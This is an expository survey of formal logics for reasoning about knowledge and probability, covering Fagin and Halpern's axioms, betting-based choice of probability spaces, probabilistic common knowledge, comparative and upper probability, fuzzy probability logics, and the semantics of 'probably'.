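Objectivity suits public chances, such as those of a coin that everyone is about to see tossed. When agents have different information, objectivity and consistency together can make one agent's probability depend on what another has seen. Suppose agent 2 has seen the coin land heads and agent 1 has not. Then K_2 h is true, so w_2(h) = 1 by consistency and w_1(h) = 1 by objectivity. This makes w_1(h) a poor measure of agent 1's degree of belief in h.

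State-determined probability means that agents know their own probabilities. Economists commonly assume it, typically with an agent who starts from a prior over all the states and conditions it on the cell R_i(s). The two-space model of the bit and the coin violates this assumption, because 0H and 1H are in the same cell but have different spaces. The model does satisfy uniformity, which allows a cell to split into several parts, one for each outcome of a choice that has no probability. State-determined probability implies uniformity if consistency also holds, because every state in S_(i,s) is then in R_i(s).

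If every atomic sentence has a measurable extension, so does every propositional formula, but a formula with a knowledge operator may not. Suppose there are four states, p is true at states 1 and 2, and agent 1 can measure only {1, 2}, {3, 4}, their union and the empty set. If agent 2's cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, then K_2 p is true only at state 1. Agent 1 therefore has a probability for p but none for "agent 2 knows p".

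Perry uses the Monty Hall problem to show how to reason without measurability. A car is behind one of three doors, with probability 1/3 each. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open door 2 or door 3, and we may know nothing about how he chooses. "The car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2" then has no probability, only bounds of 0 and 1/3. But "the car is behind door 3 and the host opens door 2" has probability 1/3, because the host then has no choice. So if he opens door 2, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is between 0 and 1/2, and switching to door 3 is never worse than staying. The familiar answer, that switching wins with probability 2/3, requires the further assumption that the host chooses at random.

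### Completeness and complexity

Fagin and Halpern's axiom system combines the S5 axioms for each K_i with the axioms for weight terms and linear inequalities from the logic without knowledge. If measurability is not assumed, the inequalities for inner measures replace additivity. The system is sound and weakly complete, and remains sound and weakly complete under any combination of the five conditions if we add the corresponding axioms.

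The proof constructs a finite model for each consistent formula f. Its states are the maximal consistent sets that we can form from the subformulas of f and their negations. If f has n subformulas, there are at most 2ⁿ such sets. Two states are in the same cell for agent i if they contain the same formulas of the form K_i φ. The weight formulas in a state give a system of linear inequalities for the weights of the states, which has a solution for the same reason as in the logic without knowledge. (Uniformity requires extra copies of some states.)

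The proof also yields a small-model theorem that every satisfiable formula has a model of size at most exponential in the formula's length, so the logic is decidable. Deciding validity is PSPACE-complete for most combinations of conditions, as it is for the knowledge of several agents without probability. The exception is consistency without uniformity or state-determined probability, which makes the problem complete for exponential time. The measures can then vary freely within a cell, so "with probability 1" can describe the successive steps of a computation, and a single K_i formula can impose a rule on all of them. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* that fuzzy versions can also stay within PSPACE for models with finite branching.

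### Choosing a space by imagining a bet

The axioms don't determine which probability space an agent should have. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and looks at it, while agent 1 sees nothing. One could argue that agent 1's probability for heads is still 1/2, or that it is now 0 or 1 because the coin has landed, and agent 1 doesn't know which. In *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, Halpern and Tuttle (1993) found different choices of probability space in the literature on distributed systems and explained them with a betting game.

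Suppose agent 1 accepts every bet on heads that costs 1 dollar and pays at least 2 dollars if the coin landed heads. If the opponent has not seen the coin either, agent 1's expected gain is at least 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0. But an opponent who has seen it can choose to offer the bet only when the coin landed tails, and agent 1 then loses every time, however high the payoff.

Halpern and Tuttle call a bet safe if the agent's expected gain is never negative, whatever strategy the opponent uses. Against an opponent j, the appropriate space for agent i at s contains the states that both agents consider possible, R_i(s) ∩ R_j(s). Agent i then knows that φ has a probability of at least α exactly when it is safe to accept all bets on φ that pay at least 1/α times the stake. If the opponent has the same information as agent 1, the space contains both outcomes of the toss and heads has probability 1/2, but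 if the opponent has seen the coin, it contains only the actual outcome.

To apply this to the bit and the coin, we assume for now that each bit has a prior of 1/2. If the opponent doesn't know the bit, agent 1 can safely accept any payoff of at least 12/7 for heads, because heads has probability 7/12. An opponent who knows the bit could offer exactly 12/7 only when the bit is 0. Agent 1's expected gain would then be 12/7 × 1/2 − 1, a loss of 1/7 of a dollar per bet. A minimum payoff of 2 is safe against both opponents. So the single space describes a bet against an opponent who doesn't know the bit, and the two spaces describe a bet against one who does.

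The opponent's knowledge is one of three factors that Halpern and Tuttle treat as adversaries. Another adversary makes all the choices that have no probabilities, as the computer does when it selects the bit in the original story. A third decides when the bet takes place, which matters if the agent has no clock. Such an agent's probability for "the most recent toss landed heads" may depend on when the opponent offers the bet.

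This account explains why reasonable people chose different spaces and gives each choice a use. It also makes w_i harder to read as a degree of belief. Agent 1 has the same evidence and state of mind whether or not the opponent has seen the coin, but the appropriate value of w_1(h) differs between the two cases.

### Knowledge and certainty

Knowledge is not equivalent to probability 1. Consistency guarantees that whatever an agent knows has probability 1 for that agent, but the converse fails in three kinds of case.

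K_i φ always implies φ, but an agent can assign probability 1 to something false if the actual state has weight 0. A truth can also have probability 1 without being known. For example, an agent who has seen none of an endless series of fair tosses assigns probability 1 to at least one landing heads, but can't rule out the state in which they all land tails. In the model with two spaces, "the bit is 0" has probability 1 at 0H, although the agent has no idea what the bit is. These probabilities are appropriate for a bet against someone who knows the bit, so it would be misleading to call the agent certain that the bit is 0.

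Knowledge and probability 1 coincide in finite models where S_(i,s) is always the whole cell R_i(s) and every state in it has positive weight.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

State-determined probability implies that agents know their own probabilities, and uniformity implies that they are certain of them, meaning that they assign them probability 1. *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs* (Samet 1997) studies the certainty condition for one agent and finitely many states. Under its triviality axiom, a person who believes f to degree p is certain of believing it to that degree. Agents in Harsanyi type spaces satisfy this axiom. It is called triviality because first-order beliefs then determine beliefs about one's own beliefs.

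The triviality axiom implies that people are also certain about which beliefs they lack. A person who does not believe f to degree p believes it to some other degree q. By triviality, the person is certain of believing f to degree q, and hence certain of not believing it to degree p. Samet proved that the axiom holds in a model exactly when the states divide into groups such that all the states in a group have the same measure, and that measure gives the group probability 1.

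Some philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey, reject triviality because people can be unsure of their own degrees of belief. But someone who believes f to degree p and is unsure of this must give positive probability to having some other degree of belief in f, which raises the question of what makes p the real one. Skyrms and Jeffrey hold that p is the average of the degrees the person might have, weighted by how probable the person considers each. Samet calls this the averaging axiom.

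Here is a model that satisfies averaging but not triviality. The statement f is true only at state 2.

| State | Person's measure at this state | Degree of belief in f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 2: 1/2, state 3: 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | state 2: 1 | 1 |
| 3 | state 3: 1 | 0 |

At state 1, the person believes f to degree 1/2, but gives probability 1/2 to believing it to degree 1 and 1/2 to believing it to degree 0. The average of these two degrees is 1/2, as the axiom requires, though the person gives probability 0 to their actual degree of belief.

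However, states 2 and 3 both satisfy triviality, so the person at state 1 is certain that triviality holds. Samet proved that averaging always implies certainty of triviality. The proof treats the measures as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Averaging means that the measure at each state does not change if the process takes one more step. From state 1, for example, the process moves to state 2 or state 3 and then stays there. Averaging therefore allows very little doubt about one's own beliefs, because triviality can fail only at states to which the person never gives any weight.

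Samet also showed that averaging is equivalent to a principle called reflection: given that one's degree of belief in f is p, one's degree of belief in f is p. This is a form of Miller's principle, which connects two probability functions, in which both functions represent one person's beliefs. Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, states that this form is valid in exactly those arrangements of states and measures that satisfy uniformity. Uniformity implies the principle, but the converse is false, and the correct condition is Samet's weaker one, averaging. In the model above, the principle holds at all three states, whichever sentences are true there, but uniformity fails because state 1 gives positive weight to states with different measures.

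### Common knowledge with a threshold

A statement φ is common knowledge in a group G if everyone in G knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. Many agreements seem to require common knowledge, but many practical systems cannot achieve it. In the standard example, the coordinated attack problem, two generals want to attack together but can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. However many confirmations arrive, the sender of the last one never learns whether it arrived.

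Fagin and Halpern therefore defined a probabilistic version of common knowledge. Let E^b_G φ mean that every agent i in G knows that w_i(φ) is at least b. Let F¹ be E^b_G φ, F² be E^b_G(φ ∧ F¹), F³ be E^b_G(φ ∧ F²), and so on. The formula C^b_G φ, "φ is common knowledge with probability at least b", is true when every formula in this sequence is true. C^b_G is a separate operator because the language has no infinite conjunctions.

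Suppose general A tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, A attacks and sends ten messengers to general B. The enemy captures each messenger with probability 1/2, independently of the others. B attacks if at least one arrives. Let φ be "either both attack or neither does".

- If the coin lands heads, A gives φ a probability of 1 − 1/2¹⁰ = 1023/1024. If it lands tails, A gives φ probability 1.
- If a messenger arrives, B gives φ probability 1. If none arrives, either the coin landed tails (probability 1/2) or it landed heads and the enemy captured all ten (probability 1/2048). B then gives φ a probability of 1024/1025.

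Both generals therefore give φ a probability above 0.99 at every state, so F¹ is true everywhere for b = 0.99. Then φ ∧ F¹ has the same probability as φ, so F² is also true everywhere, and the same argument applies at every later stage. So φ is common knowledge with probability at least 0.99, even at the state where the enemy captures all ten messengers and A attacks alone.

The result depends on the choice of probability spaces. The calculation here conditions on each general's own information. Halpern and Tuttle also analysed coordinated attack and found that different opponents in the betting game correspond to different levels of guarantee. Against an opponent who knows everything that has happened so far, φ has probability 0 once the enemy has captured all ten messengers. General A can't rule out that capture after heads, so A no longer knows that φ has a probability of at least 0.99.

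Dov Monderer and Samet proposed a different definition, which requires only that E^b_G φ, E^b_G E^b_G φ and all further repetitions are true, without joining φ, E^b_G φ, E^b_G E^b_G φ and so on together at each stage. The two definitions can give different results because "probability at least b" is not closed under conjunction. The following model for two agents, with b = 1/2, is an example. Each of an agent's cells consists of the states with the same weights for that agent.

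| State | φ | Weights for agent 1 | Weights for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | state 1: 1/2, state 2: 1/2 | state 1: 1/4, state 3: 3/4 |
| 2 | false | state 1: 1/2, state 2: 1/2 | state 2: 1/2, state 4: 1/2 |
| 3 | false | state 3: 1 | state 1: 1/4, state 3: 3/4 |
| 4 | true | state 4: 1 | state 2: 1/2, state 4: 1/2 |

E^b_G φ is true only at states 2 and 4, because only there do both agents give φ a probability of at least 1/2. At state 2, agent 1 gives this pair of states probability 1/2 and agent 2 gives it probability 1. E^b_G E^b_G φ is therefore true at state 2, as are all further repetitions, so φ is common knowledge there in Monderer and Samet's sense. But F² is false at state 2. Agent 1 considers only states 1 and 2 possible there, and of these, φ is true only at state 1 and E^b_G φ only at state 2, so agent 1 gives their conjunction probability 0.

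Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder (2019), in *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*, find Monderer and Samet's definition more intuitive. But they adopt the definition of Fagin and Halpern, who considered it more suitable for coordinated attack and for agreement among processors when some are faulty. At state 2, agent 1 believes to degree 1/2 that φ is true, but is sure that if φ is true, agent 2 gives it a probability of only 1/4, which would be a poor basis for acting together.

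### Adding quantifiers

Tomović and colleagues extend Fagin and Halpern's logic to a first-order language, with probabilities on the states as in Halpern's type 2 models. With quantifiers, the logic can express the difference between knowing that some object has a property and knowing which object has it. In a lottery, an agent can know that some ticket wins, K_i ∃x Wins(x), without knowing which one, so ∃x K_i Wins(x) is false.

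Every state in their models has the same domain of objects, and each name denotes the same object at every state. In effect, it is common knowledge which objects exist and what their names are. This assumption suits problems in which agents are unsure about facts but not about which objects exist. It also makes the Barcan formula valid: if agent i knows of each object that it satisfies φ, then agent i knows that all objects satisfy φ.

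There may also be infinitely many agents. Economists sometimes model an economy this way, and it is convenient when nobody knows an upper limit on a group's size. "Everyone in G knows φ" is then no longer a finite conjunction, so it needs its own operator and an inference rule with a premise for each member of G.

Even without quantifiers, common knowledge makes compactness fail, just as probability thresholds do. The set containing ¬C_G φ, E_G φ, E_G E_G φ and so on has no model, although every finite subset of it has one. With quantifiers, no system with finite proofs is even weakly complete. Tomović and colleagues therefore use rules with infinitely many premises. They keep the Archimedean rule for probabilities and add a rule that infers C_G φ from all the iterations of E_G φ. Both rules also apply inside other operators. With these rules, they prove strong completeness. Their basic system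 leaves knowledge and probability independent, but they show how to add the consistency condition.

Vaishak Belle, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Hector Levesque extended first-order epistemic logic by combining degrees of belief with an operator for "only knowing". If p is all an agent knows, then the agent doesn't know an unrelated statement q, whereas knowing p leaves open whether the agent also knows q. The operator is useful for working out what an agent should believe, and to what degree, given exactly the information in a knowledge base. That information may be incomplete or include probabilities.

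### If every state has the same measure

Fagin and Halpern's models can have a different probability space for each agent at each state. Halpern also studied certainty in the case where a single agent has one fixed measure on a countable set of states. Writing Cert φ for w(φ) = 1, he proved that the valid principles are exactly those of KD45, a modal logic often used for belief. In KD45, an agent cannot be certain of a contradiction and is certain of what they are and are not certain of, but they can be certain of something false, so Cert φ → φ is not valid. With a fixed measure, the states where the agent is certain of something false have a total weight of 0. If every state has positive weight, this never happens and certainty obeys S5, like knowledge.

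World-dependent measures allow weaker logics. For instance, if the measure at each world assigns that world positive probability, Cert φ → φ is valid, but people can still be uncertain about their own certainties.

If we add knowledge relations to a model with a fixed measure, every true statement about probability is true at every state, so every agent knows it. An agent therefore can't be unsure whether a coin is fair, with probability 1/2 of heads, or biased, with probability 2/3. The model instead needs a prior over the two coins, and if each has prior probability 1/2, the probability of heads is 7/12. The fixed measure also violates consistency, the condition that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, when an agent learns something with probability less than 1. An agent who sees the coin land heads knows h, the statement that it landed heads, but w(h) is still 7/12.

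Conditioning removes the conflict. If agent i's measure at s is the fixed measure conditioned on R_i(s), which represents what i knows at s, then consistency and state-determined probability both hold. An agent who has seen heads gives heads probability 1, one who has seen only the bit gives it 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the bit, and one who has seen nothing stays at 7/12. The fixed measure serves as a common prior, so it must assign probabilities to everything that anyone might learn, including the bit.

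## Can the operators do without numbers, a single measure or two truth values?

A common prior needs an exact probability for everything anyone might learn, and people rarely have such numbers. They may still be sure that one event is more probable than another, that a probability lies between two limits, or just that an event is probable. Logicians have built formal languages for each of these weaker judgements.

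### Comparing without numbers

Comparative probability logic replaces the operators L_r with a single operator, ≽, that compares the probabilities of two formulas. The formula φ ≽ ψ, read "φ is at least as probable as ψ", is true at w if and only if μ_w(⟦φ⟧) ≥ μ_w(⟦ψ⟧). The formula φ ≻ ψ, read "φ is more probable than ψ", means that φ ≽ ψ is true and ψ ≽ φ is false. Krister Segerberg published a complete axiom system in 1971, and Peter Gärdenfors simplified it in 1975.

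The usual argument for this language is psychological. Ibeling and colleagues cite Suppes, who held that people can make comparative judgements directly but not numerical ones, and they add that comparative judgements seem more stable over time. Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019), in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, give the example of a voter who thinks her second choice is more likely to win than her first and votes accordingly, without needing numerical probabilities. The language does lose detail, since p ≻ ¬p is true whether p has probability 0.51 or 0.99.

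Which comparisons can come from a probability measure? Bruno de Finetti conjectured that a measure exists whenever the comparisons meet these conditions:

- Every statement is at least as probable as a contradiction, and a tautology is more probable than a contradiction.
- For any φ and ψ, either φ ≽ ψ or ψ ≽ φ.
- If φ ≽ ψ and ψ ≽ χ, then φ ≽ χ.
- If γ is incompatible with both φ and ψ, then φ ≽ ψ if and only if φ ∨ γ ≽ ψ ∨ γ.

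The last condition expresses additivity without using numbers. The conjecture is true for up to four worlds, but Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted it in 1959 with an ordering of the subsets of a set of five worlds.

We can build such an ordering from an ordinary measure. Give worlds 1 to 5 the weights 1/24, 5/24, 6/24, 2/24 and 10/24. Exactly four pairs of non-overlapping, non-empty sets then have equal weight:

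| First set | Second set | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | {1, 2} | 6/24 |
| {2, 4} | {1, 3} | 7/24 |
| {1, 5} | {2, 3} | 11/24 |
| {1, 2, 3} | {4, 5} | 12/24 |

We break every tie in favour of the second set, and do the same wherever two sets differ only by one of these pairs. For example, {3, 4} becomes less probable than {1, 2, 4}. All other comparisons stay the same. No more than two sets have the same weight, so breaking the ties creates no cycles, and de Finetti's conditions still hold.

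But no measure fits the new ordering. Worlds 1, 2 and 3 each occur twice in the first column and twice in the second, and worlds 4 and 5 occur once in each, so the two columns have the same total weight under any measure. But if every first set weighed less than its partner, the first column would have the smaller total.

### Scott's condition and lists of formulas

De Finetti's conditions don't rule out this conflict because it involves four comparisons at once. In 1964 Dana Scott stated a condition that rules out all such conflicts. If two lists, φ₁, …, φₙ and ψ₁, …, ψₙ, have equally many true formulas at every world, and φᵢ ≽ ψᵢ for every i below n, then ψₙ ≽ φₙ. This holds because the probabilities in the two lists have the same sum, so the φs cannot be more probable in every comparison. Heifetz and Mongin's rule about two lists rests on the same reasoning but adds numerical bounds. In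 the example, the first three rows imply that {1, 2, 3} is at least as probable as {4, 5}, which contradicts the fourth.

Segerberg and Gärdenfors both used Scott's condition as a series of axioms, one for each n. Delgrande and colleagues point out that the axiom's formula for "equally many are true" grows exponentially with n, and Segerberg called the condition "formidable". Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of axioms can replace it. However, a rule called polarization can. It lets a proof introduce a new atomic sentence that splits an event into two equally probable halves.

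Delgrande and colleagues change the language instead, so that ≽ compares finite lists. The formula

φ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ φₘ ≽ ψ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ ψₙ

is true when the probabilities on the left add up to at least as much as those on the right. A finite number of axiom schemes is now enough. One allows us to join comparisons: if Φ₁ ≽ Ψ₁ and Φ₂ ≽ Ψ₂, then Φ₁ ⊕ Φ₂ ≽ Ψ₁ ⊕ Ψ₂. Another makes φ ⊕ ψ equal in probability to φ ∨ ψ when φ and ψ exclude each other. Scott's condition becomes a theorem for every n. Delgrande and Renne, in an earlier paper with the same title, proved the system complete for models with finitely many worlds.

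In the five-world example, the joining axiom combines the first three comparisons into one comparison of lists. The axiom about exclusive formulas then splits each set into its worlds. Cancelling the worlds that both lists share leaves a comparison that contradicts the fourth row.

Delgrande and colleagues think this is still probability without numbers, because their axioms use no arithmetic. However, a formula may occur several times in a list, so their language can express numerical bounds in the same way as Ibeling and colleagues' language, including every linear inequality with rational coefficients. It seems fairer to call it a logic of sums that uses repeated formulas in place of numerals.

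Ibeling and colleagues conclude that a ban on sums is an artificial restriction. Satisfiability is NP-complete with or without sums, so the ban doesn't make reasoning easier in this sense, and with it we lose the finite axiom system. Someone who accepts all the laws of probability therefore has little reason to avoid sums. The purely comparative language is more useful to someone who wants to give up one of the laws, such as the requirement that any two statements be comparable.

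### More than one measure

That requirement is doubtful when information is missing. Halpern and Pucella describe drawing a marble at random from a bag of 100, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Each possible proportion gives a different measure, and we have no basis for calling blue at least as probable as yellow or the reverse.

Their logic keeps all the measures. The upper probability of a statement is the least upper bound of its probabilities under them, and the lower probability is the greatest lower bound.

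| Colour drawn | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.7 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Blue and yellow are mutually exclusive, and each has an upper probability of 0.7. The upper probability of "blue or yellow" is also 0.7 rather than the sum, 1.4, because blue and yellow reach 0.7 under different measures.

The formulas are the familiar linear inequalities, except that w(φ) now denotes the upper probability of φ. A separate term for lower probability is unnecessary, because the lower probability of φ is 1 − w(¬φ). In place of additivity there is an axiom about covering. Suppose that at least k of the formulas φ₁, …, φₘ are true at every world, and at least k + n of them wherever φ is true. Then

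w(φ₁) + … + w(φₘ) ≥ k + n·w(φ).

This is because, for any measure μ in the set, the expected number of true formulas in the list is at least k + n·μ(⟦φ⟧), and the upper probabilities add up to at least this expected number. Since this holds for every μ in the set, the sum is also at least k + n times the least upper bound of μ(⟦φ⟧).

An example from Halpern and Pucella shows that simpler laws are not enough. Three mutually exclusive statements a, b and c each have upper probability 3/8, and the disjunction of any two has upper probability 1/2. The natural laws for pairs of exclusive statements allow a ∨ b ∨ c to have an upper probability between 3/4 and 7/8. But the three two-part disjunctions cover a ∨ b ∨ c twice, so twice its upper probability is at most the sum of theirs, 3/2, and its upper probability cannot exceed 3/4.

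The completeness proof must handle covers of any size, even in a finite model, because a list may repeat formulas. Halpern and Pucella proved that for each number of worlds, covers up to some finite size suffice, but their proof gives no way to calculate that size. Satisfiability stays NP-complete even though a model can contain infinitely many measures. A satisfiable formula of length ℓ has a model with at most ℓ² worlds and ℓ measures, so it always has a short certificate.

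Upper probabilities do not fully determine the set of measures. If we learn that the 70 marbles are either all blue or all yellow, only two measures remain, but every number in the table stays the same, so no formula of the language can express what we have learned. Upper probabilities also do not determine conditional upper probabilities, which the logic leaves out.

### Probable to a degree

In all these logics, every formula is either true or false, but "Rain is probable" seems truer when the chance of rain is 0.9 than when it is 0.6. In 1995 Petr Hájek and colleagues proposed that the formula Pr(α), read "α is probable", has a degree of truth equal to the probability of α.

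The language has two layers, so the probability of α is the degree of truth of Pr(α), not of α itself. The inner layer contains ordinary formulas, such as α, which are true or false at each world. The outer layer starts from the formulas Pr(α) and combines them with the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, which work on degrees from 0 to 1. Negation turns the degree x into 1 − x. An implication from a formula of degree x to one of degree y has degree 1 if x ≤ y, and 1 − x + y otherwise. The outer connectives are truth-functional and probability is not, but this causes no conflict because the degree of Pr(p ∧ q) comes directly from the measure, not from the degrees of Pr(p) and Pr(q).

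Additivity is simple to state in Łukasiewicz logic, which has a sum capped at 1. Pr(α) always has the same degree as the sum of Pr(α ∧ β) and Pr(α ∧ ¬β).

*Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) adds accessibility relations to the outer layer. In its example, a robot fetches the correct item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. Let c be "the robot fetches the correct item", and let □ refer to the situation after someone flips the switch. Then Pr(c) → □Pr(c) means roughly "flipping the switch does not make success much less probable". This formula has degree 1 when the light is off, because flipping the switch raises the probability of success, and degree 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4 when the light is on.

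The same symbols can describe an agent who doesn't know whether the light is on. □Pr(c) then has the lowest degree that Pr(c) takes in the accessible worlds, 0.2, and ◇Pr(c) has the highest, 0.8. These are the lower and upper probabilities of c, expressed by combining two operators already in the language.

The language can also express thresholds. Applying the operator Δ to a formula gives degree 1 if the formula is completely true and 0 otherwise, so Δ(0.7 → Pr(α)) expresses the same condition as L_0.7 α. Without Δ, the formula means "the probability of α is not much below 0.7", and it has degree 0.9 if α has probability 0.6. These threshold formulas cannot go inside Pr, so the 2025 language cannot express probabilities of probabilities.

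The main result of the 2025 paper is about how hard it is to decide whether a conclusion is completely true wherever all the premises are. This problem is PSPACE-complete for the full language if each world has only finitely many accessible worlds, and for a restricted language without that limit. Halpern and Pucella's logic is probably easier to decide, but it has one set of measures for the whole model, while the 2025 paper's logic has a separate set for each world.

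The limit on accessible worlds affects which formulas are valid. Suppose an action has infinitely many possible outcomes, which give p the probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The upper probability of p after the action is 1, but no outcome gives p probability 1. With finitely many outcomes, some outcome always gives p its upper probability.

In their 2026 logic of probability, action and knowledge, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár allow operators for knowledge and action in both layers. In their auction examples, Pr_A(K_B rare) gives bidder A's probability that bidder B knows the item is rare, and K_A Pr_B(strong) gives the lowest probability that, as far as A knows, B might assign to A having a strong hand. Validity is still PSPACE-complete for models with finite branching, and some fragments of the language need only polynomial time.

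Graded truth simplifies the notation and makes rough comparisons easier to state, but it does not add expressive power. Paolo Baldi and colleagues showed in 2020 that the propositional fuzzy logics have the same expressive power as the logics of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, with translations that preserve which conclusions follow.

The statement α can itself be vague, as in "the next visitor is tall". *Non-Expansive Quantitative Coalgebraic Logic*, a paper accepted for the 2027 Computer Science Logic conference, discusses two ways to allow this without separate layers. "Probably" can stand for the expected degree of truth. For "generally", one takes, for each degree d, the smaller of d and the probability that the statement is true to degree d or more, then chooses the largest result. If "the next visitor is tall" has degree 1 with probability 0.4 and degree 0.5 with probability 0.6, then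 "probably" gives 0.7 and "generally" gives 0.5. For a statement that is never partly true, both give its probability. The paper also proves that satisfiability for "generally" is in PSPACE, in a language with limited connectives. The best known upper bound for "probably" is EXPSPACE.

### "Probably" in ordinary English

Linguists have mostly kept two truth values for "probably" and argued about what makes it true. *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics* (Quigley 2026) adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's threshold account, in which "probably φ" is true when φ has a probability above 1/2 among the worlds compatible with the available information. "It's not the case that probably not φ" then means that φ has a probability of at least 1/2.

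"Probably φ" is better read as "φ has a probability above 1/2" than as "φ has a probability of at least 1/2". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests language models on inferences that Yalcin analysed, sets the condition at 0.5 or more. This makes "probably heads" and "probably tails" both true for a fair coin, but Yalcin counts it as a valid inference that if φ is probable, ¬φ is not.

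"Must" may belong on the same scale. On one view, "it must be raining" requires rain at every world compatible with the information, while Daniel Lassiter argues that a high probability below 1 is enough. Quigley treats the choice between these views as an open empirical question. A drawback of Lassiter's view is that "must" would no longer be closed under conjunction.

A different objection is that "probably" involves no number at all. Hamblin doubted in 1959 that people who say it will probably rain are using the numerical concept of probability, even vaguely. Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, define "probably φ" as "φ is more likely than ¬φ". Delgrande and Renne propose a comparative reading of weak conditionals too, on which "If it rains, the picnic will probably be cancelled" means that rain with a cancellation is more probable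 than rain without one.

Earlier accounts without numbers gave some wrong results. Angelika Kratzer's account ranked the worlds and counted φ as at least as likely as ψ if, for every ψ-world, some φ-world ranked at least as high. If the six outcomes of a fair die rank equally, "it lands on six" is then at least as likely as "it lands on one, two, three, four or five". Yalcin used such failures to argue for probability measures, which avoid them.

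Holliday and Icard reply that something weaker than a probability measure also avoids them. It is enough that a comparison between two statements depends only on the worlds where exactly one of them is true. For instance, "Brazil or Qatar will win" is at least as likely as "the US or Qatar will win" exactly when Brazil is at least as likely to win as the US. The resulting logic has essentially de Finetti's axioms, and it correctly classifies all sixteen inference patterns in their list, thirteen as valid and three as invalid. So the five-world ordering passes all these tests, although no probability measure fits it.

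If there is a measure, the two accounts of "probably" agree, because φ is more probable than ¬φ exactly when its probability is above 1/2. They differ on whether speakers need a measure, and the sixteen patterns cannot settle that. Instances of Scott's condition could, since they include inferences that hold for probability measures but do not follow from de Finetti's axioms. But these inferences require a speaker to weigh several comparisons at once, and ordinary speakers may not have firm intuitions about them.

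## Is the probability measured over worlds or over objects?

The word "probably" has a further ambiguity. "A bird can probably fly" may be about birds in general, or about one bird whose abilities the speaker doesn't know. Halpern (1989), in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, separates the two with a pair of sentences:

- A randomly chosen bird flies with a probability greater than 0.9.
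- Tweety, a particular bird, flies with a probability greater than 0.9.

The first sentence states a statistical probability, and whether it is true depends on how many birds fly. The second states a degree of belief. Tweety either flies or doesn't, and the number measures how confident someone is that Tweety does. Halpern interprets the first sentence with a measure on the objects of a domain and the second with a measure on possible worlds. This choice did not arise for most of the logics discussed so far, because propositional languages have no variables ranging over objects, and so no objects to measure.

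### Why a measure on worlds misses "most birds fly"

Could a measure on worlds handle both sentences? Bacchus examines the obvious ways to translate "more than 90% of birds fly" and rejects them. One is to attach a probability to a universal statement:

w(∀x(Bird(x) → Fly(x))) > 0.9.

The universal statement is false at any world with even one flightless bird, so if every world has a penguin, the statement has probability 0, even if 95% of birds fly at each world. The formula can also be true where the statistic is false. Suppose all birds fly at worlds with a total weight of 0.95, and no birds fly at the rest. With a fixed measure, the formula is then true at every world, including those where no bird flies.

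Peter Cheeseman proposed a conditional probability for each object instead:

∀x (w(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) > 0.9).

The statistic is about a randomly chosen x, but this formula is about every x, so a single known exception makes it false. If we are sure that c is a bird and nearly sure that it can't fly, the probability that c can fly given that it is a bird is close to 0. Cheeseman thought that further knowledge about c, such as that it is an ostrich, would solve the problem. But the formula conditions only on c being a bird, so it stays false whatever else we know about c.

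Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl used similar formulas for defaults, which are rules that allow exceptions. "Birds fly" then means that each object has a probability close to 1 of flying, given that it is a bird, and "penguins don't fly" works the same way. It is also certain that all penguins are birds. Bacchus shows that nobody who accepts all this can be much more than 50% sure that any given object is a penguin. The true limit is far lower. If "close to 1" means at least 0.9, then for any object t,

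0.9 · w(Penguin(t)) ≤ w(Penguin(t) ∧ ¬Fly(t)) ≤ w(Bird(t) ∧ ¬Fly(t)) ≤ 0.1 · w(Bird(t)),

so the probability that t is a penguin is at most 1/9. Someone looking straight at a penguin would have to give up one of the defaults.

Bacchus also concludes that the limit applies to "there are penguins", but this doesn't follow, because a disjunction can be more probable than any of its disjuncts. Suppose exactly one of 100 birds is a penguin, and each bird is equally likely to be it. If only the penguin is flightless, each bird flies with probability 0.99 and both defaults hold, yet there is certainly a penguin. So the problem arises only for penguins that we can identify, but this is still a serious problem for a theory of defaults. Friedman, Halpern and Koller (1998), in *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited*, likewise warn against confusing statistical conditionals such as "most birds fly"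 with subjective ones.

Bacchus objects that a measure on worlds does not express statistics easily, but he does not claim that it never can. First-order logic can encode set theory, and therefore counting. If there are exactly ten birds, for example, an ordinary formula with quantifiers and equality can state that at least nine fly. But we would need to know the number of birds in advance, and the formula gets longer as that number increases.

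A measure on objects has the opposite limitation. In a single world, Tweety either flies or doesn't, whichever object is picked at random. "Tweety flies" therefore has probability 1 or 0, and "Tweety flies with a probability greater than 0.9" is equivalent to "Tweety flies".

### Type 1 structures put weights on objects

Halpern's type 1 structures have three parts:

- a domain D, which is a non-empty set of objects
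- an interpretation, which settles what each name denotes and which objects each predicate is true of
- a measure on D, which gives each object a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1

The truth of a formula with variables also depends on an assignment, which gives each variable an object. The term w_x(φ) denotes the total weight of the objects d for which φ is true when x is assigned d and the other variables keep their objects. The subscript binds x as ∀x and ∃x do, so w_x(Black(x)) and w_y(Black(y)) are equal.

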